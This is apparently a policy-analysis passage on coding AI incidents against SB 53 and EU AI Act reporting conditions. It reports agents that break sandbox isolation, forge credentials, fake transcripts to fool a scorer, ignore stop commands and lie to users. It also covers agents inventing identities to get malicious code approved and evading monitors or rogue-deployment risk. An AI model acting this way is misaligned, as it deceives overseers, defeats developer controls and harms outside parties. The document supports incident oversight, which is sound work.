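| A bug keeps a warehouse agent running after a stop command, and a worker is hurt | 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) | Clause 3, if a malfunction counts as loss of control |

The law treats the two altered logs differently, but they get the same code because the subdomain doesn't record the target of the deception or the setting. The warehouse accident is a more serious problem because it may be reportable, and a coder who searches only 7.1 won't find it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that domain 7 accounts for 22% of incidents and that the overwhelming majority of those are in 7.3. A search for loss of control therefore has to include many ordinary failures.

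MIT's causal taxonomy doesn't fill the gap. Its intent field records whether an outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. A voice-cloning scam counts as intentional even though no model deceived its developer. A coder could narrow the search to incidents in subdomain 7.1 that an AI caused intentionally. But the repository codes the intent of deceptive alignment as "other", so a filter built on the same logic could drop the cases clause 4 covers.

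### Trackers of misbehaviour

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for AI misbehaviour in screenshots and chat logs that users post online. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London built with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. "Scheming" here means the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. The prototype also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both.

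Between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, the software collected 3,391,950 posts from X. One language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger one scored those from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. Models may have misbehaved more often, or people may have used more agents or reported more of what they saw, and the data can't separate these explanations.

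For each post, the stronger model fills in misalignment and covertness (each from "none" to "very high"), harm, whether the event was an experiment, the models and companies involved, and the type of evidence. No field records whom the model deceived, whose controls it got around, or whether anyone accessed or changed its weights. The harm rubric has seven levels, with "catastrophic" at the top, but the output format stops at "very high".

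Two human experts scored 52 posts and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. Both figures are for the overall score, so they don't establish that coders would agree on covertness, the field that matters most for clause 4.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes a narrower approach. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness, which are defined in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Both scales have four tiers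 based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involves an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing logs. METR cautions that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they missed or didn't disclose.

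*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* measures how often two behaviours occur in transcripts of coding sessions. A language model uses a rubric to detect "overselling", in which the agent exaggerates how complete or well checked its work is, and "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens oversight or review of that work. Monitor evasion is unusually close to part of clause 4, although the person reviewing the work is usually a customer.

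### What counts as loss of control

SB 53 does not define "loss of control," and researchers use the term for very different events. The strictest definitions require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues take this criterion from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, uses a similar definition and notes that, according to the same report, systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such risks.

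The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, sets a lower bar for loss of control. It describes models that diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes, even if this lasts only ten minutes. The Observatory uses the term more broadly still. Its July count, reported in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers systems that escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully.

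Three incidents from the Observatory's data show how much depends on the choice. An agent built with the OpenClaw framework deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud division was using internally, deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

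| Definition of loss of control | Email deletion | Kiro outage | Invented review queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear path to regaining control | No | No | No |
| The system obscures its activities or resists shutdown | Yes | No sign of it | Arguable |
| The operator can't prevent or constrain the outcome | Probably, while it lasted | Unknown | No |
| The system escapes control, lies, ignores instructions or acts harmfully | Yes | Yes | Yes |

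IST's definition fits clause 3 best. The clause applies as soon as one person suffers a bodily injury, and a legislature that set the threshold so low probably did not mean only systems that nobody could bring back under control. The broadest definition covers too much, because lying to a user takes no control away from anyone, and clause 4 already covers one kind of deception. IST's definition also covers malfunctions, such as the warehouse agent that misses a stop command. Coders who adopt it still need evidence that someone tried to intervene or that intervention would have failed, and the public account of the Kiro outage includes neither.

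Clause 3 also doesn't specify who has to lose control. In the Observatory's highest-scoring incident, at 8 out of 9, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published an article shaming the volunteer who rejected the code. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assessed the same incident with a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response. "Loss of developer control" triggers immediate escalation under that framework, but the matplotlib incident received only an "alert", the middle of three outcomes. An owner can lose control of an agent while the model's developer could still cut off its access, so a coder should note whose control failed.

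Nobody was physically injured in any of these four events, so none of them meets clause 3 under any definition. For now, the choice of definition changes how many incidents a database lists as loss of control but has much less effect on how many look reportable.

### Whom the model deceived

The Observatory's covertness field is the nearest match for deception, but it has the same values whoever the target is. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved files to disk when it hadn't, and the user lost the data. In another, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which then falsely told Gemini that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. A screenshot from a third incident appears to show Claude's hidden reasoning passing obfuscated text to the separate model that summarises the reasoning for users.

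Only the last of these could count as deceiving the developer, because the summariser is part of Anthropic's own system for showing the model's reasoning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not verify that screenshot. All three incidents could receive a high covertness score, so a database user filtering on that score could not pick out the one that might matter under clause 4.

METR's deceptiveness scale has a related problem because it covers deception of the user, while the legal condition concerns deception of the developer. A high score is good evidence for the legal condition when the users are the developer's own engineers. But 18 of the 44 incidents come from METR's own capability tests, where an agent that fakes a result deceives an outside evaluator. That is deception of the developer only if the evaluator counts as part of the developer's monitoring.

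Clause 4 also requires that the deception be used "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. METR's tiers are the closest match, because they separate agents that stay within a task's bounds from those that subvert routine security or monitoring, but they don't record whose security or monitoring it was. In one Observatory incident, OpenAI's coding agent Codex recognised that it was in a read-only sandbox and wrote a file anyway. In another, an owner revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service, and the agent took over a second agent's account. Only the Codex incident plausibly involves a developer's controls, because OpenAI built the sandbox, whereas the owner imposed the Discord restriction. Even so, Codex may have broken the sandbox's restriction without deceiving anyone.

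It is unclear whether the subversion has to succeed, because "to subvert" can describe an aim as well as a result. METR found that no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased logs, which would rule out many of its incidents if clause 4 requires success. Many more could still qualify if an attempt is enough. A single yes-or-no value for "subverted monitoring" would not show whether an attempt succeeded.

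### Tests and internal use

Clause 4 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the Observatory's true-or-false field for experimental deployments covers every kind of test. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* concerns cybersecurity evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute. Starting on July 26, 2026, agents reportedly took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Some of the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and others on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The event was plainly experimental, but the evaluators were testing hacking skill, so the exclusion would probably not apply if an agent had hidden its actions from its developer.

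The Observatory removes experimental events from its totals, so it would have dropped this one. METR's inclusion rule is closer to the statute because it excludes evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour but keeps misbehaviour that turns up in tests of ability. The exclusion is still slightly too broad, because a test designed to elicit power-seeking could produce unexpected deception, which METR would leave out and clause 4 might include. METR also uses the rule only to select incidents, so its tracker has no field for it that a coder could copy.

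MIT's timing field is an imperfect substitute because "after deployment" is a reasonable value when an evaluator tests a model that is already on sale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only 2% of incidents are coded as pre-deployment.

California's reporting form has an item for internal use, but no scheme records it directly. The AIID has fields for developer and deployer. If they list different companies, the event was probably not internal use, but the same company can appear in both fields whether or not the use was internal. A record of the Kiro outage would list Amazon twice, and so would a record about a shopping assistant that Amazon offers to the public. The Observatory's experimental field doesn't help either, because engineers doing ordinary work with an internal tool are not running an experiment.

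### Weights, computing power and catastrophic risk

Stolen model weights have no dedicated field. The MIT taxonomy's subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems would cover both an intruder copying a model's weights and a malicious email tricking an assistant into leaking a customer's calendar. If the model copies its own weights, a coder might choose subdomain 7.1 instead. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists copying weights to external servers among the behaviours it links to loss of control. One legal condition is therefore spread over at least two categories that also include many other events.

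The Observatory's self-replication category is misleading here. In one of its examples, an agent called JARVIS created and launched a second agent, VISION, without asking its user. The description doesn't suggest that any weights moved, and the new agent could have sent its requests to the same hosted model. Clause 1 also covers unauthorised modification, which leaves no copy behind, and none of the schemes has a value for it.

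Databases don't record training compute, so a coder has to use the model's name to look up a published figure or an outside estimate. The name is often unreliable. According to Gomez and colleagues, the model behind the matplotlib agent is unidentified. In another of the Observatory's incidents, a user asked a Kimi agent from the Chinese company Moonshot to start Claude Opus, and the agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Anyone who took the name from the conversation would have looked up the wrong model. The Observatory's model field also lists every model a post mentions or shows, so the record of the video transcription could name both Claude and Gemini without showing which one misbehaved.

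Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to match. Harm scores don't measure it, because an agent that secretly switches off a log may increase this risk without doing any damage. An optional view of METR's incident chart comes closer by highlighting incidents whose severity approached what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

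The statute requires an increase, though, and the highlighted region shows only a level. In its study of February and March 2026, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Compared with that baseline, another agent that could start a minimal rogue deployment would show little increase, while a deployment that survived a serious shutdown attempt would show a clear one. The coder would still have to connect the event to harm above the catastrophic threshold through one of the three kinds of conduct in the statute.

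### The crosswalk for behaviour and setting

The grades work as they did for the harm conditions. None of the tracker values covers more than a small set of incidents.

| Legal condition | Nearest existing value | Grade | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (clause 3) | MIT: subdomain 7.1 | Partial | Whether anyone could intervene; malfunctions go elsewhere |
| Deception aimed at the developer (clause 4) | Observatory: covertness | Field broader | The target |
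| Subversion of the developer's controls or monitoring (clause 4) | METR: tiers for subverting security or monitoring | Field broader | Whose controls they were |
| Evaluation designed to elicit the deception (clause 4) | Observatory: experimental deployment | Field broader | The purpose of the test |
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, weights (clause 1) | MIT: subdomain for attacks on AI systems | Partial | Whether weights were involved; self-copying may go elsewhere |
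| Internal use (reporting form) | AIID: same developer and deployer | Field broader | Who was using the model |
| Training compute above 10^26 operations (all clauses) | None; AIID's implicated systems give a name to look up | None | The figure itself |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk (clause 4) | METR: incidents near a rogue deployment | Partial | The baseline, and the scale of possible harm |

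When a database field is broader than the legal condition, a "no" in that field should rule the condition out. This is less reliable for covertness than the grade implies. The Observatory's model processes one post and its images, so "none" may mean only that the screenshot left out the part where the agent lied. A coder can use the covertness field to decide what to read first, but should enter "unknown" unless the evidence covers the whole episode.

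### Why the fields are missing

The general schemes start with harm to people, property or rights and work back to the system that caused it. Clause 4 describes an event without harm, so these schemes have nothing to classify. In July 2026, for example, the Observatory reported over 300 incidents, nearly double the June figure. The OECD's monitor has a single record for the whole surge, and the attached explanation bases the label on realised harms. The record leaves out the details that would distinguish one agent's behaviour from another's.

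Press coverage makes this worse because journalists favour stories with a victim, and incidents such as an agent giving itself permission to edit a file rarely have one. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, fewer than half as many as the Observatory counted in July alone. The two figures aren't comparable as measures of danger, since many of the Observatory's incidents would fail the AIID's test of harm or near harm. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the AIID for the incidents they had found and saw only a small fraction of them.

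Posts on X have their own bias, because they come from users. An engineer at a frontier developer who sees an unreleased model tamper with a monitor is unlikely to post a screenshot. METR negotiated access to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but companies shared only two of the tracker's 44 incidents privately. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. That share reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others.

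Gomez and colleagues describe a further difficulty they call detection asymmetry. Developers can see the dangerous behaviour but often don't learn what happens afterwards, and the people who could assess the harm never see the behaviour. Clause 3 requires both the behaviour and the resulting harm. A developer's log might record an agent ignoring a stop command, and a hospital might treat the person the agent hurt, without anyone connecting the two.

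Some designers also left these fields out on purpose. The same framework drops intent because an initial assessment can rarely establish it, and deployment environment because no comparable domain, such as public health or finance, uses it at that stage. Those choices are reasonable for deciding quickly whether to raise an alarm, but SB 53 makes some of the same facts decisive, so a legal coder can't skip them.

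### The logs that would settle each condition

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes the information investigators need to work out why an agent failed. The paper sorts this information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. Activity logs cover both the model and its scaffolding, the code that passes prompts to the model and carries out its actions. Investigators could also use most of these records to answer the questions that arise under SB 53.

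| Condition | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Timestamped stop commands and later actions; scaffolding logs that show whether the commands reached the model |
| Deception aimed at the developer | Reasoning traces, to compare with what the model did and what it told the developer |
| Subverted controls or monitoring | Outputs of classifiers and other safeguards; records of changes to them |
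| Evaluation designed to elicit deception | System and user prompts; the evaluators' test plan |
| Access to weights | The agent's tools, credentials and actions; access logs for the weight storage |
| Internal use | User and session identifiers |
| Training compute | Internal training documentation |
| Materially increased risk | Earlier evaluation results; access to the same model version to repeat the event |

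Two of these records, the evaluators' plan and the storage access logs, are not on the paper's list. The prompts may show what a model had to do in a test, but clause 4 depends on what the evaluators hoped to find out, which their plan shows. Storage access logs matter when an outsider or an employee takes the weights, because the agent may play no part in the theft and its activity log would then be blank.

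Reasoning traces need more care than any other evidence of deception. They are easy to take at face value, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore advise extra caution with incidents that rest mainly on such traces. A sentence like "I should hide this" is weaker evidence than an altered log, so a coder who has both should record the log as the basis for the answer.

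Outsiders seldom get the information needed to explain an AI agent's behavior. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses EchoLeak as its case study, a flaw through which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. Public advisories described what the attack did but left out the logs and design details that would explain why the agent complied. For future incidents, the paper recommends putting redacted logs in reports and keeping the full versions for investigators who ask.

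A developer that has the logs may still not notice the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. By the time someone notices, the logs may be gone. As of 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. If an agent on a customer's account began to hide its actions in March and nobody noticed until May, even the developer might have to answer "unknown" about how the deception began.

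## Two 2026 incidents coded against both laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Companies don't usually publish the records needed to determine whether an incident meets a legal condition, but OpenAI published its own account and let two research groups read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Even with that evidence, a coder who checks every condition would code the breach as "unknown" under both laws.

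### The breach and its dates

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well models can hack. The test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Without human instruction, the agents got around the isolation, passed messages to each other through an unapproved channel, and attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

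*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the second account, by METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it did not cover the safeguards or the extent of the compromise. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own report. The evidence for events before July 7 or after July 13 therefore consists mostly of OpenAI's own statements.

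A coder has trouble with names and dates before assessing any legal condition. OpenAI calls the main model "Internal Model 1", while METR and Redwood call it the "highly-persistent internal model". A coder who didn't realize that both names refer to the same model would list two models in the database.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the incident. By OpenAI's account, agents left their first message in May, during training, and reached Hugging Face on July 10 or 11. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. A security alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, and the company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's Office, which sued OpenAI in November, gives a different account. According to its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned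 of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the deadline was August 4. But OpenAI also admits that in late May an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. If the months of activity count as one incident, someone could argue that the deadline passed in June, before the attack on Hugging Face had started. It is better to give the attack its own record, with its own discovery date, and link it to a record of the earlier activity.

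### Three clauses that need harm

The answers below apply California's definition to the attack. "Not met" means the evidence points against the condition, and "unknown" means the evidence is too incomplete to tell.

| Clause | Condition | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Frontier model | Unknown, very likely met | OpenAI describes the main model's scale only as comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol |
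| 1 | Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, weights | Unknown | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster; OpenAI's summary reports no access to weights |
| 1 and 3 | Death or bodily injury | Not met | Nobody was physically hurt |
| 2 | Some harm resulted | Met | Agents took private data and credentials |
| 2 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Not met | No injuries and limited financial harm |
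| 2 | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Met | No human directed the attack |
| 2 | The model contributed materially, in a single incident, and no exclusion applies | Met | The agents carried out one coordinated attack themselves |
| 2 | The catastrophic risk was foreseeable and material | Unknown | The Attorney General calls the attack foreseeable; no court has ruled |
| 3 | Loss of control | Unknown | OpenAI's first intervention did not stop the agents, but it was not aimed at stopping them |
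| 4 | Deceptive techniques | Met | Agents faked entries in their own transcripts |
| 4 | Aimed at the developer | Unknown | The main target was an automated scorer |
| 4 | Used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Unknown | Agents got past controls, but mostly without deception |
| 4 | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Met | The test measured hacking skill |
| 4 | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Unknown | The Act sets no baseline |

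Clauses 1 and 3 fail for lack of an injury, regardless of the other answers, but the answer on loss of control is still worth recording. In early July, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused. It closed one route and rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board. The agents had a new board running by July 8. The team never really tried to stop the agents, because it was repairing a service and did not yet understand what they were doing, although the new board makes it look as if the operator could not constrain the outcome. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19, once it had noticed what the agents were doing.

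Whether the incident meets clause 2 depends on the reading. On the narrow reading it doesn't, because the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. On the broad reading, the theft of data is enough harm if the same attack could foreseeably have caused more than $1 billion in damage. That possibility can't be dismissed, because the agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters. But nobody has published an estimate, so the answer on the broad reading is "unknown".

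### "Did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), gave the only official interpretation so far at an August 10 hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee. He said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. A Cal OES spokesperson later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but did not specify which condition the breach failed to meet.

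Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in July, had found the answer "far from clear". They dismissed the three clauses that require harm, then examined the fourth. They thought the breach might meet any one of its conditions but was much less certain to meet all of them. They could not determine whether it met the deception condition, because public reporting at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

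Snow spoke sixteen days before the reports that answered that question. His statement and its date belong in a field for official findings because the statement gives the responsible agency's conclusion. It should not overwrite the coder's own answers on clause 4, which rest on evidence that was not public when he spoke. It was also a remark at a hearing, not a ruling, and a court could disagree with it.

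### Whom the agents deceived

METR and Redwood's findings are strong evidence of deception. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked. Those fakes were tests of the method and easy to notice. Agents also tried to rewrite records of their earlier actions, though the investigators did not see them alter the authoritative copy.

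The target of the deception is less clear. The agents had found the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scorer would reject a correct answer if they had obviously cheated to get it. Most of the faking was meant to get past that check. The investigators searched for attempts to deceive people and found that agents "only rarely" seemed motivated to do so. Their representative example of the most severe cases was a harmful code change that an agent had submitted to Hugging Face. Its misleading description could have fooled only people who did not work for OpenAI.

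There is a good argument that tricking a scoring program counts as using deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer". OpenAI ran its own version of the scorer, and it says it runs such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need. A false score would mislead the company about a dangerous ability. Nobody watches 1,200 agents by eye, so if clause 4 covered only the deception of humans, it would exclude most of the oversight that developers rely on.

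The next condition, that the deception must serve to subvert "controls or monitoring", is harder to apply, because deceiving an evaluator does not necessarily subvert either. The agents went to great lengths to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer did not contain, and OpenAI had not switched on its monitors of the models' written reasoning for these tests. The faked transcripts meet the condition if "to subvert" describes an aim, but not if it requires success, because they subverted nothing.

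The test's isolation was one of OpenAI's controls, and the agents defeated it, but mostly by exploiting software flaws, which isn't deception in any ordinary sense. The one exception in OpenAI's timeline is that on July 13, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services. A forged credential is a false signal to an access control, and it worked. This may be the best single piece of evidence for clause 4, and it doesn't depend on the debate over the faked transcripts.

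If forged credentials count as deception, so does a great deal of ordinary hacking, but the clause has other conditions that exclude it. The controls must belong to the developer, and the event must show an increase in catastrophic risk.

### What the test was designed to elicit

Press coverage treated the fact that this was a test as decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running and covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Both statements go too far. Clause 4 does not require harm, and its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen "outside of an evaluation", which also goes too far because the other three clauses contain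 no such exclusion.

The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a piece of software to break into. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, and the August reports support them. OpenAI lists cheating, unauthorised communication and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident, and doesn't say the test was meant to measure any of them.

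"Designed to elicit" refers to a test's purpose, not to its predictable side effects. A developer might argue that this test was bound to produce cheating, because no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. If a predictable side effect were enough, the law would protect developers more for running careless tests than for running careful ones.

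The first message boards appeared during training runs in May and June. Training is not an evaluation, so the exclusion can't cover what the agents did then. It is unknown whether the agents deceived OpenAI in those weeks, because METR and Redwood looked at almost nothing from before July 7.

### Whether the risk increased

Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt, so they considered the breach far less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the Act is meant to address.

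OpenAI, by contrast, seems to be reporting a change. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that highly capable agents are "now able" to work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The company's published risk assessments from before July would be the best baseline for measuring that change. Another is METR's finding from February and March that agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation but not sustain it against a determined effort to end it. In July, agents kept up an unapproved network for days and rebuilt it after a cleanup, but nobody had made a determined effort to stop them, so the July events don't clearly exceed METR's baseline.

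OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can drop more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about customer use, but it does little to help a developer's case under SB 53, because the Act also covers internal use, where those protections were missing.

The breach is therefore still coded "unknown" under California's definition. The case that it was reportable is stronger than it was on August 10, mostly because of the forged credentials and faked transcripts. The increase in risk is still the requirement the breach is most likely to fail.

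### What the lawsuit relies on

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) highlights the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. In the announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it conducted such experiments under strict control, and it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

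The theory in the complaint's introduction is about unsafe testing and false assurances, not a failure to report, and it would still apply if Cal OES is right that OpenAI had nothing to report. The first page names two legal bases, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which is California's unfair competition law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. SB 53 is not listed, but an argument from the reporting duty remains possible because plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law to pursue breaches of other statutes.

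The suit makes allegations, so it doesn't justify changing a code from "unknown" to "met" until a court rules. Its foreseeability claim supports SB 53's condition that a catastrophic risk be foreseeable. But if the attack was widely foreseeable, it is harder to argue that it demonstrated an increase in risk over what was already known, which is another of the law's conditions.

### The same breach under the EU definition

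| Condition of Article 3(49) | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Met | The agents went far beyond their assigned tasks |
| Direct or indirect causal link | Met | The agents carried out the attack |
| Death or serious harm to health | Not met | Nobody was physically hurt |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Not met | The accounts describe stolen data and access, with no lasting loss of an essential service |
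| Breach of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights | Unknown | Agents took private data; whether it included personal data is unclear |
| Serious harm to property | Unknown | Compromised servers and copied data, but no published repair cost |
| Serious harm to the environment | Not met | Nothing in either account suggests any |

It is unclear whether the rights and property clauses apply, though the rights clause seems more likely to. Read literally, it would be met if one person's data were affected, but "limited private data" does not sound like the large-scale interference that the Commission's draft guidance would require. Under the property clause, copied data remains usable, but a server that intruders have controlled may need rebuilding before anyone can trust it, which is closer to the draft's idea of damage.

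*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the firmer view that the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The claim about future incidents follows almost directly from Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, because an escaped agent's behaviour doesn't determine whom it harms. If the same agents had found the answers on a server that held nobody's personal data and that its owner could restore in an hour, the failure at OpenAI would have been identical, but no listed harm would have followed. The claim that this breach was reportable requires at least one of the two open clauses to apply, and on the public evidence it isn't certain that either does.

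Even if the breach was a serious incident, it was legally reportable only if someone had a duty to report it. Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. OpenAI never released the internal model that carried out most of the activity, so the duty may depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR and Redwood estimate accounted for roughly 5%. According to OpenAI, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market by then, a marketed model directly caused part of the harm, and the duty does not depend on how the Act treats unreleased models.

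The incident could also be reportable under the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A signatory that noticed this on July 19 would have had to submit its first report by July 24.

In October, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says the AI Office sent the requests after it found that documents both companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers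 dispute whether the Act covers these events, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A coder should not enter an information request as an official finding.

Telling the AI Office about an incident also differs from filing a formal report. Herbosch notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI filed a formal report about the German wiki. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of a third event, the RubyGems incident, and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI's incidents thus had at least two different reporting statuses within a few months, and a yes-or-no field for "reported to the EU" would not distinguish them.

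### False identities and malicious code

In August 2026, reports emerged that an Anthropic model had created false identities to win approval for malicious code. These reported facts are enough to meet one condition of clause 4, because an invented identity is a false signal. Whether the incident meets the other conditions depends on who was approving the code.

| Condition of clause 4 | Approvers outside Anthropic | Approvers at Anthropic |
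|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques | Met | Met |
| Aimed at the developer | Not met by the false identities themselves | Met |
| Used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Not met by the false identities themselves | Met, if code review is one of those controls |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Unknown | Unknown |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Unknown | Unknown |

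If the approvers were volunteers who maintain a public software project, clause 4 does not cover their deception, however elaborate it was. Clause 4 is about developers losing track of what their own models are doing, and the drafters left deception of everyone else to the clauses that require harm. This may seem perverse, since a model that invents several people to get harmful code past strangers seems more alarming than one that fakes a line in its own transcript.

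The words "by the false identities themselves" matter because a model can deceive outsiders without hiding anything from its developer. Its logs may show exactly what it is doing, and Anthropic could read them at any time. If the model also doctors the logs, it commits a second deception with a different target, so a coder who has found the first should keep looking for the second. Similarly, the misleading code change in the Hugging Face breach was aimed at people at Hugging Face, while the faked transcripts from the same week were aimed at OpenAI's scorer, and a single value for "deceptive" would merge the two.

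The outline has no information on injuries, access to weights or financial loss. Because an empty field is not coded as "no", clauses 1 to 3 stay at "unknown" until a fuller account rules them out. The same rule applies to the EU definition. A malfunction is likely, since no provider documents this as intended behaviour. Harm depends on whether anyone approved and ran the code. If a reviewer caught it first, the event was a near miss, which Article 3(49) excludes. If the code ran and wiped a company's files, the loss could amount to serious harm to property.

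The matching developer and season are also not enough reason to treat this as the same event as the break-ins at three organisations that the AI Office asked Anthropic about. Merging the two would make the AI Office's interest in one look like interest in the other.

### If the target had been a hospital

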